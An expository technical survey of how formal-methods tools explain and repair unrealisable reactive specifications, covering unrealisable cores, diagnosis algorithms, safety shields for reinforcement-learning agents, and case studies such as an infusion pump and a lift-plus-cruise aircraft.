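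The list of requirements that clash at a dead end can also be too long. At (3,2), R1 and R2 clash because the car would have to slow to speed 1 with a vehicle close behind. If the car started there and the designer deleted R2, the car could slow down, but it would then reach (1,1), where the environment can make it break R1 whatever speed it picks. For a car starting at (3,2), the core is therefore R1 alone, and R2 only makes the failure happen one step earlier.

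The conflicting constraints that Kind 2 prints apply to one dead end, the state at the end of a trace. FRET's circular diagram instead shows sets of requirements that are unrealisable as a whole, so the two tools may list different conflicts for the same specification.

### Computing a core

*Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2008) defined minimal explanations of unrealisability and gave algorithms for computing them. The simplest algorithm removes each guarantee in turn and checks whether the rest of the specification is still unrealisable. If so, it discards the guarantee permanently; otherwise, it puts the guarantee back.

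Suppose the car has a fourth rule, R4, that a lamp must be on exactly while the car is moving. Removing any one of R1, R2 or R3 makes the specification realisable, so the tool keeps all three. It discards R4 because the specification is still unrealisable without it.

One pass is enough because unrealisability is monotonic: adding guarantees to an unrealisable specification can never make it realisable, since they restrict the system and leave the environment as free as before. If removing a guarantee would make the specification realisable, the tool must keep it, and removing others later will not make it unnecessary. The resulting core is minimal, meaning that removing any guarantee from it would make the rest realisable, but it may not be the smallest core. If there are several minimal cores, the order of the tests determines which one the designer sees.

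This method needs one realisability check for every guarantee, and each check solves a game. Könighofer and colleagues replaced it with delta debugging, an algorithm that software engineers use to shrink an input that makes a program fail. It tries to discard many guarantees at once:

1. Split the guarantees into two halves and check each half on its own.
2. If one part is unrealisable, continue with that part only.
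3. If no part is, leave out each part in turn and check the rest. If the rest is unrealisable, continue with it.
4. If that fails too, split the set into twice as many parts and try again. Stop when the parts are single guarantees and none of them can go.

If a single guarantee out of 1,024 caused the failure, about ten rounds of halving would isolate it. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of guarantees. The tool skips some checks by recording which sets were realisable, because every subset of a realisable set is also realisable.

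In the 2009 experiments on 17 specifications with planted faults, delta debugging needed about half as many checks as one-by-one removal. Könighofer and colleagues report that it was 19 times faster in total on 16 of the specifications, taking 1,660 seconds against 31,470. On the remaining one, a buffer with 100 senders, one-by-one removal took 4,205 seconds and delta debugging had not finished after 40,000. With that case included, one-by-one removal would have been faster overall.

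Delta debugging works well when it can discard large groups early, because every later check is then fast. On the buffers with an added goal, it often found large reductions late, and it was also slower for 20 and 40 senders. In the later study with 30 planted faults, Könighofer and colleagues measured a total speed-up factor of 157, again excluding the 100-sender buffer that ran out of time. The cores were about 90% smaller than the specifications they came from.

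### QuickCore

*Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) made the search faster by using the structure of GR(1). Its algorithm, QuickCore, treats the three kinds of guarantee separately, starting with the "infinitely often" goals because a game with fewer goals is usually much quicker to solve.

QuickCore first drops all the goals. If the specification is still unrealisable, the core contains no goals, and QuickCore can also drop the "infinitely often" assumptions. Without goals, the environment wins in finitely many steps or not at all, so these assumptions make no difference. If the specification becomes realisable, QuickCore uses delta debugging to find a minimal set of goals.

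QuickCore then applies delta debugging to the step-by-step guarantees. It tests the initial guarantees last, which takes little computation because they do not affect which states are winning. It computes the winning region once and then checks, for each initial guarantee, whether the system could start inside that region if the guarantee were dropped.

The car has no goals, so the first check would remove one stage of the work. R1, R2 and R3 would remain after the second stage, and the condition that the car starts at (5,0) would remain after the third. If the designer counts that condition as a guarantee, it belongs to the core too, because a car that could choose its starting state would choose (1,0) or (2,0).

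Maoz and Shalom tested QuickCore on 40 unrealisable specifications that students had written for Lego robots and on 30 artificial ones based on the bus arbiter and the buffer. When delta debugging took more than 100 seconds, QuickCore needed on average 1.5% of that time on the student specifications and 20% on the artificial ones. QuickCore was often slower when delta debugging finished within a tenth of a second, but this hardly matters in practice. It typically made only 11 to 20% fewer checks than delta debugging, so most of the gain must have come from making each check faster.

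The cores in the student specifications contained about five guarantees out of 25. All the algorithms that Maoz and Shalom tried found cores of nearly the same size, close to that of the smallest core known to them. A designer therefore has little reason to choose between the algorithms on the quality of their cores. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether engineers find the cores useful.

They also corrected an error that can make a core misleading. Spectra, the language they worked with, lets a designer define a monitor, a variable that keeps track of something during the run. Suppose a monitor *a* starts as false, and two guarantees require an output *b* to be true at the start and always equal to *a*. A tool that searched only the guarantees would report those two. But both can be met unless *a* starts as false, so the line that sets the monitor's first value also belongs in the core. If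 the fault lay entirely inside such definitions, the older approach could return an empty core.

### Why tools remove outputs too

A core has fewer requirements to read, but Könighofer and colleagues found that playing against its counterstrategy is often harder than playing against the original specification's, because the core allows the system more moves.

With R4 in place, the car's speed determines whether its lamp is on, and the graph of possible plays has four vertices. After the tool removes R4, the lamp can be on or off in each of them, so the graph grows to eight vertices. This gives the designer an extra choice at every step that never makes a difference.

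The remedy is to remove outputs that do not contribute to the failure. The tool removes an output by rewriting each guarantee so that it holds whenever some sequence of values for that output would satisfy it. Removing the lamp returns the car's graph to four vertices. Könighofer and colleagues prove that a counterstrategy for the reduced specification also works for the original, so it still shows the designer how the system can be made to fail. In their bus arbiter example, where a signal called START had to stay off, the tool removed 70% of the 15 outputs and most of the guarantees.

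Removing outputs can make an unrealisable specification realisable. Suppose one guarantee requires the lamp to be always on and another requires it to be always off. Each can be met on its own, so removing the lamp from both leaves no conflict. The tool therefore has to keep the lamp, and the core lists it as one of the signals involved.

### One specification, several cores

A core explains one way to fail, and there may be others. Maoz and Shalom give an example with six cores, the specification of a lift that serves three floors. This lift must visit every floor infinitely often, and it must not go up unless some call button is on. The lift of Bloem and colleagues, by contrast, may park when nobody calls.

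| Core | How the environment wins |
|---|---|
| Start at floor 1; no going up without a call; keep visiting floor 2 (or, in another core, floor 3) | Nobody calls, so the lift never leaves floor 1. |
| No going up without a call; keep visiting two different floors (three cores, one for each pair) | Nobody calls, so the lift can go down to the lower floor but not back up. |
| Move at most one floor at a time; no going up without a call; answer calls from floor 1; keep visiting floor 3 | Someone calls the lift to floor 1. It can use that call to rise to floor 2, but then nobody calls again. |

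If a tool printed only the core that contains the starting floor and the visits to floor 2, the designer might let the lift start elsewhere or give up the visits to floor 2, but the specification would still be unrealisable. The rule against going up without a call is the only guarantee that appears in all six cores, so it is the only one whose removal or weakening could, by itself, make the specification realisable.

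Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores. It computes one core, then removes each of that core's guarantees in turn from the full specification. If the rest is realisable, the removed guarantee belongs to every core. If the rest is unrealisable, it contains another core, and Punch searches it in the same way. Punch therefore identifies the guarantees common to all cores early, after computing one core and making one further check for each guarantee in it.

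Of the 40 student specifications, 28 had more than one core, nine had at least ten, and four had at least a hundred. A tool that stops after the first core will therefore often miss others. Punch found every core within ten minutes for 36 of the 40 student specifications, but for only six of the 30 artificial ones. A user is unlikely to read a hundred cores, so it seems better to start with the guarantees that all the cores share. Maoz and Shalom leave open how many cores a tool should display and in what order.

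### Naming a change that resolves every core

In 2010, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem addressed the same problem with repair in mind. A repair must resolve every core, so they wanted the tool to name the requirements whose change would do that. *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* adapts a technique for finding broken parts in machines. The technique normally compares a description of how a machine should work with its observed behaviour, and looks for parts whose failure would explain the difference. An unrealisable specification has no behaviour to observe, but it already contradicts itself, so the technique can treat each guarantee as a part and look for those that explain the contradiction.

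A diagnosis is a minimal set of guarantees whose removal makes the specification realisable. Such a set must include at least one member of every core. The paper's example has three guarantees about an input I1 and an output O1:

- p1: when I1 is 0, O1 must be 1.
- p2: when I1 is 1, O1 must be 0.
- p3: infinitely often, O1 must equal I1, and a second output O2 must equal a second input I2.

There are two cores, {p1, p3} and {p2, p3}. Changing only p1 cannot work, because p2 and p3 would still clash even if p1 were removed, but a designer who saw only {p1, p3} might try it. The diagnoses are {p3} and {p1, p2}, so the designer has to change either p3 or both p1 and p2.

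The method can also treat outputs as parts. It then adds the diagnosis {O1}, which means the specification would be realisable if nothing restricted O1. No diagnosis contains O2, so the designer can look for the mistake in the first half of p3.

The method does not look for faulty assumptions, because replacing any assumption with one that can never hold makes the specification realisable. Every assumption would therefore count as a diagnosis, and the list would be useless.

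Könighofer and colleagues took a buffer with five senders and planted a guarantee that it must never store data, which makes it impossible to serve any sender. The core they obtained contained seven guarantees and concerned only sender 4. Weakening the rule that links sender 4's acknowledgement to the storage would resolve that core but leave identical ones for the other four senders. Diagnosis narrowed the problem to the planted guarantee and one output, the signal that stores data.

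Across 30 planted faults, the cores contained 358 suspect guarantees and outputs. Diagnosis reduced these to 226, each of which could resolve the failure alone. The 2010 paper describes this as 40% fewer suspects, and Könighofer and colleagues later gave the more exact figure of 37%. The number of suspect guarantees alone fell from 177 to 85. For nine specifications, the only guarantee left was the planted one.

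The extra precision takes about five times as long as computing one core. Diagnosis needs only one more check per suspect, but each of these checks runs on almost the whole specification. Most checks in the search for a core run on small parts of it. To save time, the tool first tries quick tests that settle many cases, such as whether the system can stay for ever in states that satisfy all its goals at once, and solves the full game only if these tests don't settle the case. This made diagnosis 2.7 times faster, so the difference would be larger without it.

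A guarantee that resolves the failure on its own does not necessarily contain the mistake. In six of the 30 specifications, the planted fault was a missing assumption. Diagnosis still produced suspects for these six, but they were all guarantees and outputs that had been correct before the assumption was removed.

In another example from the later paper, deleting one of the suspects would be a bad repair. A fictitious designer adds a requirement to the bus arbiter, and the specification becomes unrealisable. Changing the rule for one device's grant signal doesn't help, because the other device's grant signal causes the same conflict. Diagnosis identifies only two of the original guarantees. One requires that infinitely often the second device either has the bus or is not requesting it. The other is in the core only because it stops the arbiter from forcing the environment to break an assumption.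 Deleting it would make the specification realisable, but the resulting controller could satisfy the specification by causing behaviour that the designer had ruled out.

### Minimal explanations for robots, in plain English

Users of LTLMoP, a robot mission toolkit, write rules in restricted English and may never see a formula, because the tool translates each sentence into temporal logic. If it records which formula came from which sentence, it can trace a core back to the user's original sentences and highlight them.

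The earlier analysis by Raman and Kress-Gazit could only trace the problem to the initial conditions, the safety rules or a particular goal. For the fire-fighting robot that gets stuck, it highlighted every initial condition and every safety rule. Their 2014 method highlights only a few sentences, including the two rules that clash on the porch. Removing any one of the highlighted sentences makes the specification realisable.

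For a deadlock, Raman and Kress-Gazit take a dead end from the counterstrategy, fix the current state and the next input, and write the safety rules for that one step as a Boolean formula. No output makes the formula true, so a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be true, returns a minimal contradictory part of it. For the robot that starts in room r5 and senses a person, this part consists of the order to stay where it is and the ban on being in r5. It does not include a rule about keeping the camera on. Most solver calls took less than a millisecond.

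Raman and Kress-Gazit's example of a robot that plays hide-and-seek shows how useful such a local answer can be. The robot can count, seek or hide. It must start hiding once it has found the other player, it must keep counting until it hears a whistle, and it may never hide and count at the same time. The environment wins by letting the robot find the other player while the robot is still counting. At the next step, the robot cannot obey all three rules. The designer presumably expected the robot to find someone only while seeking, but no assumption guarantees this.

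The method joins the lists from all the dead ends in the counterstrategy. This gives a true core for the robot in r5, because the robot starts in the dead end. For the car it would give R1 and R2 but miss R3, because the formula for a dead end takes the car's position as given and leaves out how the car got there. Removing rules one at a time and repeating synthesis avoids this mistake. Raman and Kress-Gazit use that procedure for livelocks without a countertrace, such as the robot that cannot get from the deck to the porch, and note that it also works for deadlocks. Each check in the deck example took about five milliseconds, so the safer method takes little time for a specification of that size.

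Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, let people instruct a hospital robot in ordinary language. One specification has two sentences, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". The robot cannot obey both if the person goes into the kitchen and stays there. In the interactive game, when the user sees the person enter the kitchen and tries to follow, the tool blocks the move and displays the sentence that forbids it, "Avoid the kitchen".

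That sentence explains why the move is illegal, but the core contains both requirements. A user who read only the message would probably think of lifting the kitchen ban. A user who saw the whole core might instead tell the robot to wait outside until the person came out.

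## Why a safety shield for a learned agent cannot be built

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The trained agent is usually a neural network, so a designer cannot read and check its rules. A shield is a synthesised component that blocks or corrects the agent's unsafe actions while it runs. Synthesis can build a shield only if the safety requirements are realisable, and if they are not, the designer needs to know why.

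*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bouncing ball to show the benefit of a shield. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to rest, but each hit is penalised. An agent trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. An agent trained under a shield hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes and kept it bouncing in all 10,000 runs.

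### Which actions a shield allows

A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has proposed it. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) derives both from the winning region. The shield allows an action if every state that could follow lies in the winning region. It therefore blocks an action only when nothing could guarantee safety afterwards.

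Within those limits the agent is free to pursue its reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding an adversary. With a shield designed for a worst-case adversary, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal because it did not have to discover how to escape by trial and error.

A shield can also leave the agent no freedom. The car that starts at (2,0) can stay safe only by standing still, so its shield allows only speed 0. No shield exists for the car that starts at (5,0), because its initial state is losing.

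If the agent can avoid a state with no safe actions, the shield only has to keep the agent out of it. The agent cannot avoid the initial state, so if that state has no safe actions, no shield exists. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield "non-blocking" if it allows at least one action at the start and after every action it allows.

A designer could skip this analysis and have a solver look for a safe action at each step, but the solver may find none. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a robot that steers by a laser distance sensor. Their shield forbids collisions. To stop the robot from going round in circles, it also forbids any action similar to one the robot recently took in the same place. Together these rules can leave no allowed action, because each return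 to a place rules out more actions and nearby obstacles may rule out the rest. The robot then has no instruction to follow, and a default such as stopping is not always safe.

How often the shield ran out of safe actions depended on how finely Kim and colleagues divided the actions when judging similarity. With a memory of 100 steps, it ran out in 336 of 500 test episodes under the coarsest division and in none under the finest. A realisability check still showed that some combination of sensor readings and recent history would leave no safe action. The check covers all such combinations, including any that the robot can never meet, so this result does not prove that the robot would eventually get stuck. But 500 episodes without a failure do not prove that it never would, and only a shield that passes the check is guaranteed always to have a safe action.

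### Histories with no safe action left

A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. Most shields check one state at a time, so to limit speed or acceleration, a designer has to add these quantities to the state by hand. Cano and colleagues instead compute them from the car's recent positions. Speed takes two positions, acceleration three, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, four. The k-th such quantity takes k + 1 positions, but the shield has to remember only the last k, because the next position completes the set. Cano and colleagues prove that a shorter memory is not always enough.

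Their algorithm looks for histories, meaning sequences of k positions, from which no action is safe:

1. For every history, allow each action whose possible outcomes all respect the limits.
2. Put every history that has no allowed action into a conflict set.
3. Take a history out of the set. In each history that could come just before it, delete the actions that could lead to it. If this deletes the last action of a history, add that history to the set.
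4. Repeat step 3 until the set is empty.

If the initial state has no allowed action left at the end, no shield exists.

Suppose a car must not pass cell 10, and the number of cells it moves may change by at most 1 from one step to the next. The history (8,10) enters the conflict set in step 2, because the car has moved two cells and must now move at least one, which takes it past cell 10. The history (5,8) enters in step 3, because the car must now move at least two cells. Moving two produces the history (8,10), and moving more takes it past cell 10. A car standing still at cell 8 can safely stay there.

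This is the marking procedure from the fifteen-state example, applied to histories and with a different order of moves. In that example the car replied to the environment's input, whereas here the agent commits to an action before the environment picks the outcome. A history therefore has no safe action if every action has at least one bad outcome, even if the agent could have avoided a bad outcome by seeing the environment's choice first.

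When a designer limits speed, acceleration and jerk together, a faster version of the algorithm handles them in that order and drops every history already lost under the simpler limits. With a one-minute time limit, it finished nine of ten test cases, while the standard method finished six. Cano and colleagues use the ordering to save time, but it could also provide a rough explanation. If the car can keep to its speed limit from some history but cannot also keep to its acceleration limit, the designer knows that the acceleration limit contributes to the failure.

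### A grid that is too coarse

The ball's height and velocity vary continuously, so no tool can list all its states. Uppaal Coshy divides their range into rectangular cells and stores the allowed actions for each cell. It starts with the set of cells that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly removes any cell from which every action could lead outside the set.

An action is allowed in a cell only if it is safe from every point in that cell, so large cells make the shield stricter than it needs to be. Brorholt and colleagues used 1,430,000 cells for the ball, and they warn that a coarser grid can produce a shield that allows no action anywhere. A designer who saw this might rewrite the requirements, even though a finer grid would have shown that a shield exists.

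Changing the state variables can be an alternative to using more cells. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity, instead of its height and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough. The tool took five seconds, compared with 218 seconds for the large grid.

Uppaal Coshy can also make the opposite mistake and allow an unsafe action. It cannot calculate exactly which cells the ball might reach, so it simulates the ball from a few points in each cell and may miss a dangerous outcome. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test each shield afterwards with thousands of simulated runs.

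The tool does not explain why it marks a cell as unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues say such explanations could be added and would help designers debug their models.

### Two inputs that leave no integer

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* presents a method for finding such reasons in specifications that involve numbers. Each explanation is a way of choosing inputs that defeats every possible agent, so it also tells the designer that further training will not help. The main example has an integer input x, an integer output y and two rules:

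- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is at least 2, y must be below x.

The environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2. Whatever the system outputs at the first step, y must be an integer above 1 and below 2 at the second step, and no such integer exists.

The game state only needs to record whether the last x was below 2. If it was, the state is a dead end, because the environment can play x = 2 next and leave the system no permitted output. If it was not, the environment can play x = 1 and reach the dead end whatever the system does. Both states are losing, so the winning region is empty and a shield has no safe state to start from.

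A shield would exist if y could be any real number, because y = 1.5 would satisfy both rules at every step. If y stands for something like a speed or a voltage, the designer should check whether it has to be an integer before looking for a mistake in the rules.

Changing one symbol in the rules can also determine whether a shield exists. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same rules. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9, and if x is at least 10, y must be at most x. Because y may now equal x, the output 10 is always correct, and a shield exists. In the paper's example, an agent's first four outputs obey the rules. At the fifth step, the input is 10 and the agent proposes 11. The shield replaces this with 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

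### Searching k steps ahead

The method in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* looks for an explanation of one step, then two, and so on up to a limit the user sets. For k steps, it makes k copies of the variables and writes out what the rules require of them. A requirement that falls after the last step counts as met, so the search reports only violations within the k steps.

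For one step of the main example, the question is whether some x₀ defeats every y₀. None does, because the system can always choose a smaller number. For two steps, the question becomes

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ : ¬[(x₀ < 2 → y₁ > 1) ∧ (x₀ ≥ 2 → y₀ < x₀) ∧ (x₁ ≥ 2 → y₁ < x₁)]

A solver checks whether there are two inputs for which every pair of outputs breaks a rule. It finds x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2.

The researchers call an explanation with fixed inputs "unconditional": it is a countertrace that defeats the system within k steps. Any explanation the search finds is correct, because the formula covers every possible output. But the search is incomplete, since some unrealisable specifications have no countertrace of any length.

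### Inputs that react to the system

A "conditional" explanation lets the environment choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs, as a counterstrategy does. The researchers illustrate the difference with another specification over integers:

- If x is below 5, y must be above 9 three steps later.
- If x is between 5 and 9, the next y must be above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
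- If x is between 10 and 15, y must be below x.
- If x is above 15, y must be above x.

With fixed inputs, the environment needs four steps. It plays a number below 5, then any two inputs, then 10. At the last step y must be above 9 and below 10.

The environment needs only two moves if it reacts to the system. It plays x = 7 and looks at y. If y is negative, the next y must be above 9, so the environment plays 10, which also requires that same y to be below 10. If y is 0 or more, the next y must be at most 9, so the environment plays 18, which also requires it to be above 18. In both cases the system loses because it cannot meet both requirements.

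The published version of this explanation contains a misprint. It has the environment play 10 if y is below 5, and 18 otherwise. If the system answered x = 7 with y = 2, the environment would then play 10, and the system could escape with y = 9. The environment has to switch at 0 because the second rule changes there.

In the formula, only the order of the quantifiers differs:

- Unconditional: ∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁
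- Conditional: ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁

In the conditional version, x₁ comes after y₀ and may depend on it. This is the same question as in Gacek and colleagues' BaseCheck, but from the environment's side.

The conditional search is complete up to its limit, meaning that if the environment can force a violation within k steps, a conditional explanation of that length exists. The researchers also prove that every unrealisable safety specification of the kind they consider has an explanation of some finite length. This result relies on the fact that their specifications cannot freely carry numbers from one step to the next. The countdown contract of Gacek and colleagues does carry a number forward, and no fixed k is large enough for every starting number.

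If a search reaches its limit without finding an explanation, the only correct verdict is "uncertain". The researchers write that the conditional search should return "unrealisable" in this case, but then every realisable specification would be labelled unrealisable, since the search never finds an explanation for one.

### Two routes to a solver

The researchers solve these formulas in two ways. One is to give the formula directly to an SMT solver that supports the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". The solver may never finish, but any explanation it finds is correct, so this method can still be useful for arithmetic in which no algorithm always finds an answer, such as multiplication of integer variables.

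The other route first removes the numbers. It sorts the inputs into groups according to what they leave the system able to do. For the main example, the groups are as follows:

| Input | y > 1 and y < x | y > 1 and y ≥ x | y ≤ 1 and y < x | y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 2 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| x = 2 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x above 2 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

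After an input below 2, the next y must be above 1. If the next input is 2, y must also be below x, and the table shows that the system cannot do both. Playing a number above 2 instead never helps the environment, since it only gives the system an extra option.

The groups and options become Boolean variables, and the question becomes a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) without numbers. A QBF solver always finishes, given enough time and memory. Here the solver returns "below 2, then exactly 2", and the tool translates this back into numbers, such as 1 and 2. The researchers prove that the Boolean version has an explanation of length k exactly when the original does.

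Many numbers fit the same Boolean answer, so the environment could equally start with 0 or −50. An extended version of *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* suggests that designers may prefer inputs that change little from step to step, such as 1 and then 2, to see whether the environment can cause a failure without abrupt and perhaps unrealistic changes.

### What the search costs

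The researchers tested a prototype on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions. The versions differed slightly, so that only one had an explanation of the required length. The table gives the range of times for the 16 cases and, where some searches failed, the number that finished.

| Search | Steps | QBF route | SMT route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 100 | 8 to 14 seconds | 11 to 19 seconds |
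| Conditional | 10 | 6 minutes to 1.5 hours | 8 minutes to 2.2 hours (11 of 16) |
| Conditional | 20 | 8 minutes to 1.8 hours (8 of 16) | 11 minutes to 2 hours (3 of 16) |

The QBF times exclude the translation into Boolean form, which took between 3 and 7 seconds. With the translation included, the QBF method was faster in only nine of the 16 unconditional searches over 100 steps. Its advantage is much clearer for conditional explanations, where the translation takes a negligible share of the time and the SMT method often fails.

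A limit of a hundred steps is reasonable. If one requirement involves 0.2 seconds and another 20 seconds, the tool needs a hundred steps of 0.2 seconds to cover the longer one. Ten steps would cover only two seconds of the system's behaviour, so a conditional search of that length would miss every failure that takes the environment longer to force.

The researchers propose a compromise in which the environment observes the outputs only a few times during the run. This would find some explanations that a fixed input sequence cannot provide, and it should take less computation than a search in which the environment observes the outputs at every step. They leave assessing the usefulness of such explanations to future work.

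### Short explanations or fixed inputs

The researchers rate an explanation by its length k and by the number of times o that the environment has to observe the system's outputs. Lower is better for both. In the example with four rules, the unconditional explanation has k = 4 and o = 0, and the conditional one has k = 2 and o = 1. Neither is better on both measures, and the researchers do not say how a tool should choose between them.

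Fixed inputs give the designer only one sequence to check. The conditional explanation has two branches, and the number of branches can multiply with more looks. The researchers suggest that explanations with low values of k and o are easy to understand, but they did not test this on people.

Either kind is easier to read than a complete counterstrategy drawn as a state machine. The extended version includes one for a specification with only two rules. The drawing fills a page and, according to its caption, is "supposed to be unintelligible".

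Since the two kinds can reveal different faults, a designer may want both.

### A drone in the wind

The researchers illustrate this with a drone that has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. The developers train the drone until it usually reaches the goal. They then write a specification for a shield that would prevent collisions, and find that the specification is unrealisable.

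In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. The designer learns that the specification allows wind that is too strong. In the conditional explanation, the wind first blows the drone off course. The drone recovers, but then a stronger gust from the opposite direction drives it into an obstacle. The designer learns that the specification allows the wind to reverse direction from one step to the next, which real wind rarely does.

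In the extended version's drone simulator, the drone's thrust can move it by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6. A steady wind can therefore overpower the drone without changing direction. If the designer only added an assumption against sudden reversals of the wind, the shield might still be impossible to build.

Sudden reversals also occur in the simulator, which picks a new random wind at every step. They are unrealistic as weather, but the drone would regularly meet them in training. A shield that assumed steadier wind would not be guaranteed to keep the drone safe during training unless the developers also changed the simulator.

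The simulated wind is random, so a long series of the worst possible gusts is very unlikely, but a shield that guarantees absolute safety must still withstand it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings, so researchers have developed shields that accept a small probability of failure. However, shields that judge risk one action at a time, such as by blocking every action whose own risk exceeds some threshold, do not guarantee any level of safety for the whole run.

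## What the failing states tell the designer, and how to repair the specification

A failing state gives a value for every variable, so the designer can ask whether that situation could really occur and, if so, what the system should do. The names of the clashing requirements help less with either question. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) offers some evidence that concrete values matter, although it tested language models, not designers. The models had to say which actions a machine's requirements made mandatory, and a solver rejected wrong answers. The models ended with 80.0% of their answers correct when the feedback showed only the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also included a state that showed the violation. They were correcting answers, not specifications, so the gain may not carry over to repair.

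A dead end can come from guarantees that contradict each other, a missing assumption, requirements that leave the starting situation open, or a physically impossible demand. Each fault needs a different repair, and the designer often can't tell from the trace alone which fault is present.

### Two values for one output

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Gacek and colleagues checked six components of a pump's controller and found one contract unrealisable. The contract required the flow rate to be zero in two of the pump's nine modes. During a serious alarm, it required the flow rate to equal the "keep vein open" rate, a slow flow that stops the vein from closing. If the alarm went off in one of those two modes, the component had to set the flow rate both to zero and to the "keep vein open" rate, which could be above zero.

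This is a contradiction between guarantees, since two of them require different values for one output in a situation that can happen. Nothing suggests that alarms never occur in those two modes, so assuming that they don't would be a poor repair. The original English requirement was only that the pump must never exceed the "keep vein open" rate, which allows a rate of zero, but the formal version required exactly that rate. Changing "equal to" to "at most" removes the contradiction and keeps everything the engineers wanted.

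### An input combination that nobody expected

The students' microwave ovens had a component that controlled the display, including the number of seconds left to cook. One team required this number to fall by one at every step during cooking. The team also required the number to be zero if the keypad had just become enabled and nobody was pressing a digit. If the keypad becomes enabled with 30 seconds left to cook and nobody presses a digit, the display must then show both 29 and 0.

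In the specification, this looks just like the infusion pump's contradiction. But the keypad should not be enabled during cooking, so Gacek and colleagues diagnosed a missing assumption. The designer needs to know how the oven is supposed to work to see this. Once the assumption is added, the display relies on some other part of the oven to keep the keypad disabled during cooking, and that part's contract should guarantee it.

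Only one of the six teams had written component requirements that anyone could implement. The teams' tool had tested only whether the guarantees were satisfiable. The display's guarantees passed this test because they conflict only if the keypad becomes enabled during cooking.

An assumption that removes a conflict between requirements may not hold in the real system. In a flight control system with four redundant computers, one component sets the gain, the factor that scales the commands to the aircraft's actuators. The gain must be 1 if the data link between the computers has failed, and 0 if the link reports that the component has failed. These requirements conflict when a failed link reports a failed component, which neither the engineers who wrote them nor those who formalised them noticed. Gacek and colleagues suggest assuming that this never happens, but a failed link might still send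 a false report. Unless the hardware prevents this, it would be safer to decide which requirement takes priority.

### Failure at the first step

*Plenty to FRET About* describes a robot that helps people get dressed. Over ten weeks, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct requirements in FRET's restricted English. They then checked each category separately. Among the safety requirements, the checker crashed on one group, timed out on two and found four that fail at the first step. Three other categories also had failures at the first step, and one of these had several timeouts.

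The deadlocking trace for such a failure has a single state. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the requirements specify too little about the robot's initial configuration. FRET's translation of the requirements may contribute. A rule that begins "upon loss of user tracking" applies both when the robot loses track of the user and when tracking is already lost at the first step. If every sensor may report a problem as the robot starts, the robot has to respond to all of those problems with its first output.

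A trace with one state can result from a fault in the starting situation or from requirements that can clash at any time, including the first step. To find out which, the designer can add an assumption about the start, for example that no sensor reports a problem yet, and repeat the check. If the failure only moves to a later step, the requirements themselves conflict.

The dressing robot's specification also had this kind of conflict. The robot must immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. But if a spoken command is incomplete or drowned out by background noise, the robot must use several channels of communication (modalities) before confirming it. The robot cannot meet both requirements when a command is both risky and incomplete.

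Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first rule so that the robot must use several modalities before confirming any ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the outcome, so it is unclear whether the change removed the conflict. A robot that never confirmed any command would satisfy the new rule, because in FRET "A before B" holds if B never happens. To restore the duty to confirm, the designer would need to add another requirement, perhaps with a deadline, and check the whole set again.

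There may be more such conflicts. "Immediately" and "before" are the two most common timings in the set, with 44 and 38 requirements respectively. Checking by category would also miss any conflict between requirements in different categories. Three requirements about confirming, validating and blocking commands come from the same hazard but belong to three different categories.

### A landing in ten steps

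In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues describe NASA's requirements for an aircraft that takes off and lands on lifting rotors but cruises on its wings. Before landing, it must slow down and pass through two intermediate modes until only the rotors carry it. It starts at 120 knots, can change its speed by at most 10 knots per step, and may switch to rotors alone only at a ground speed of 20 knots or less.

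The first version of the requirements allowed ten steps to slow from 120 to 20 knots and make the switch. It was unrealisable because slowing down takes all ten steps and the switch takes one more. Allowing eleven steps made the requirements realisable.

At that stage the system itself chose the speeds and modes, so the environment did not cause this failure. No run met the requirements, so they were unsatisfiable as well as unrealisable. If a specification fails a satisfiability test, no reasonable assumption can make it realisable, and the designer has to change a guarantee or a number in it.

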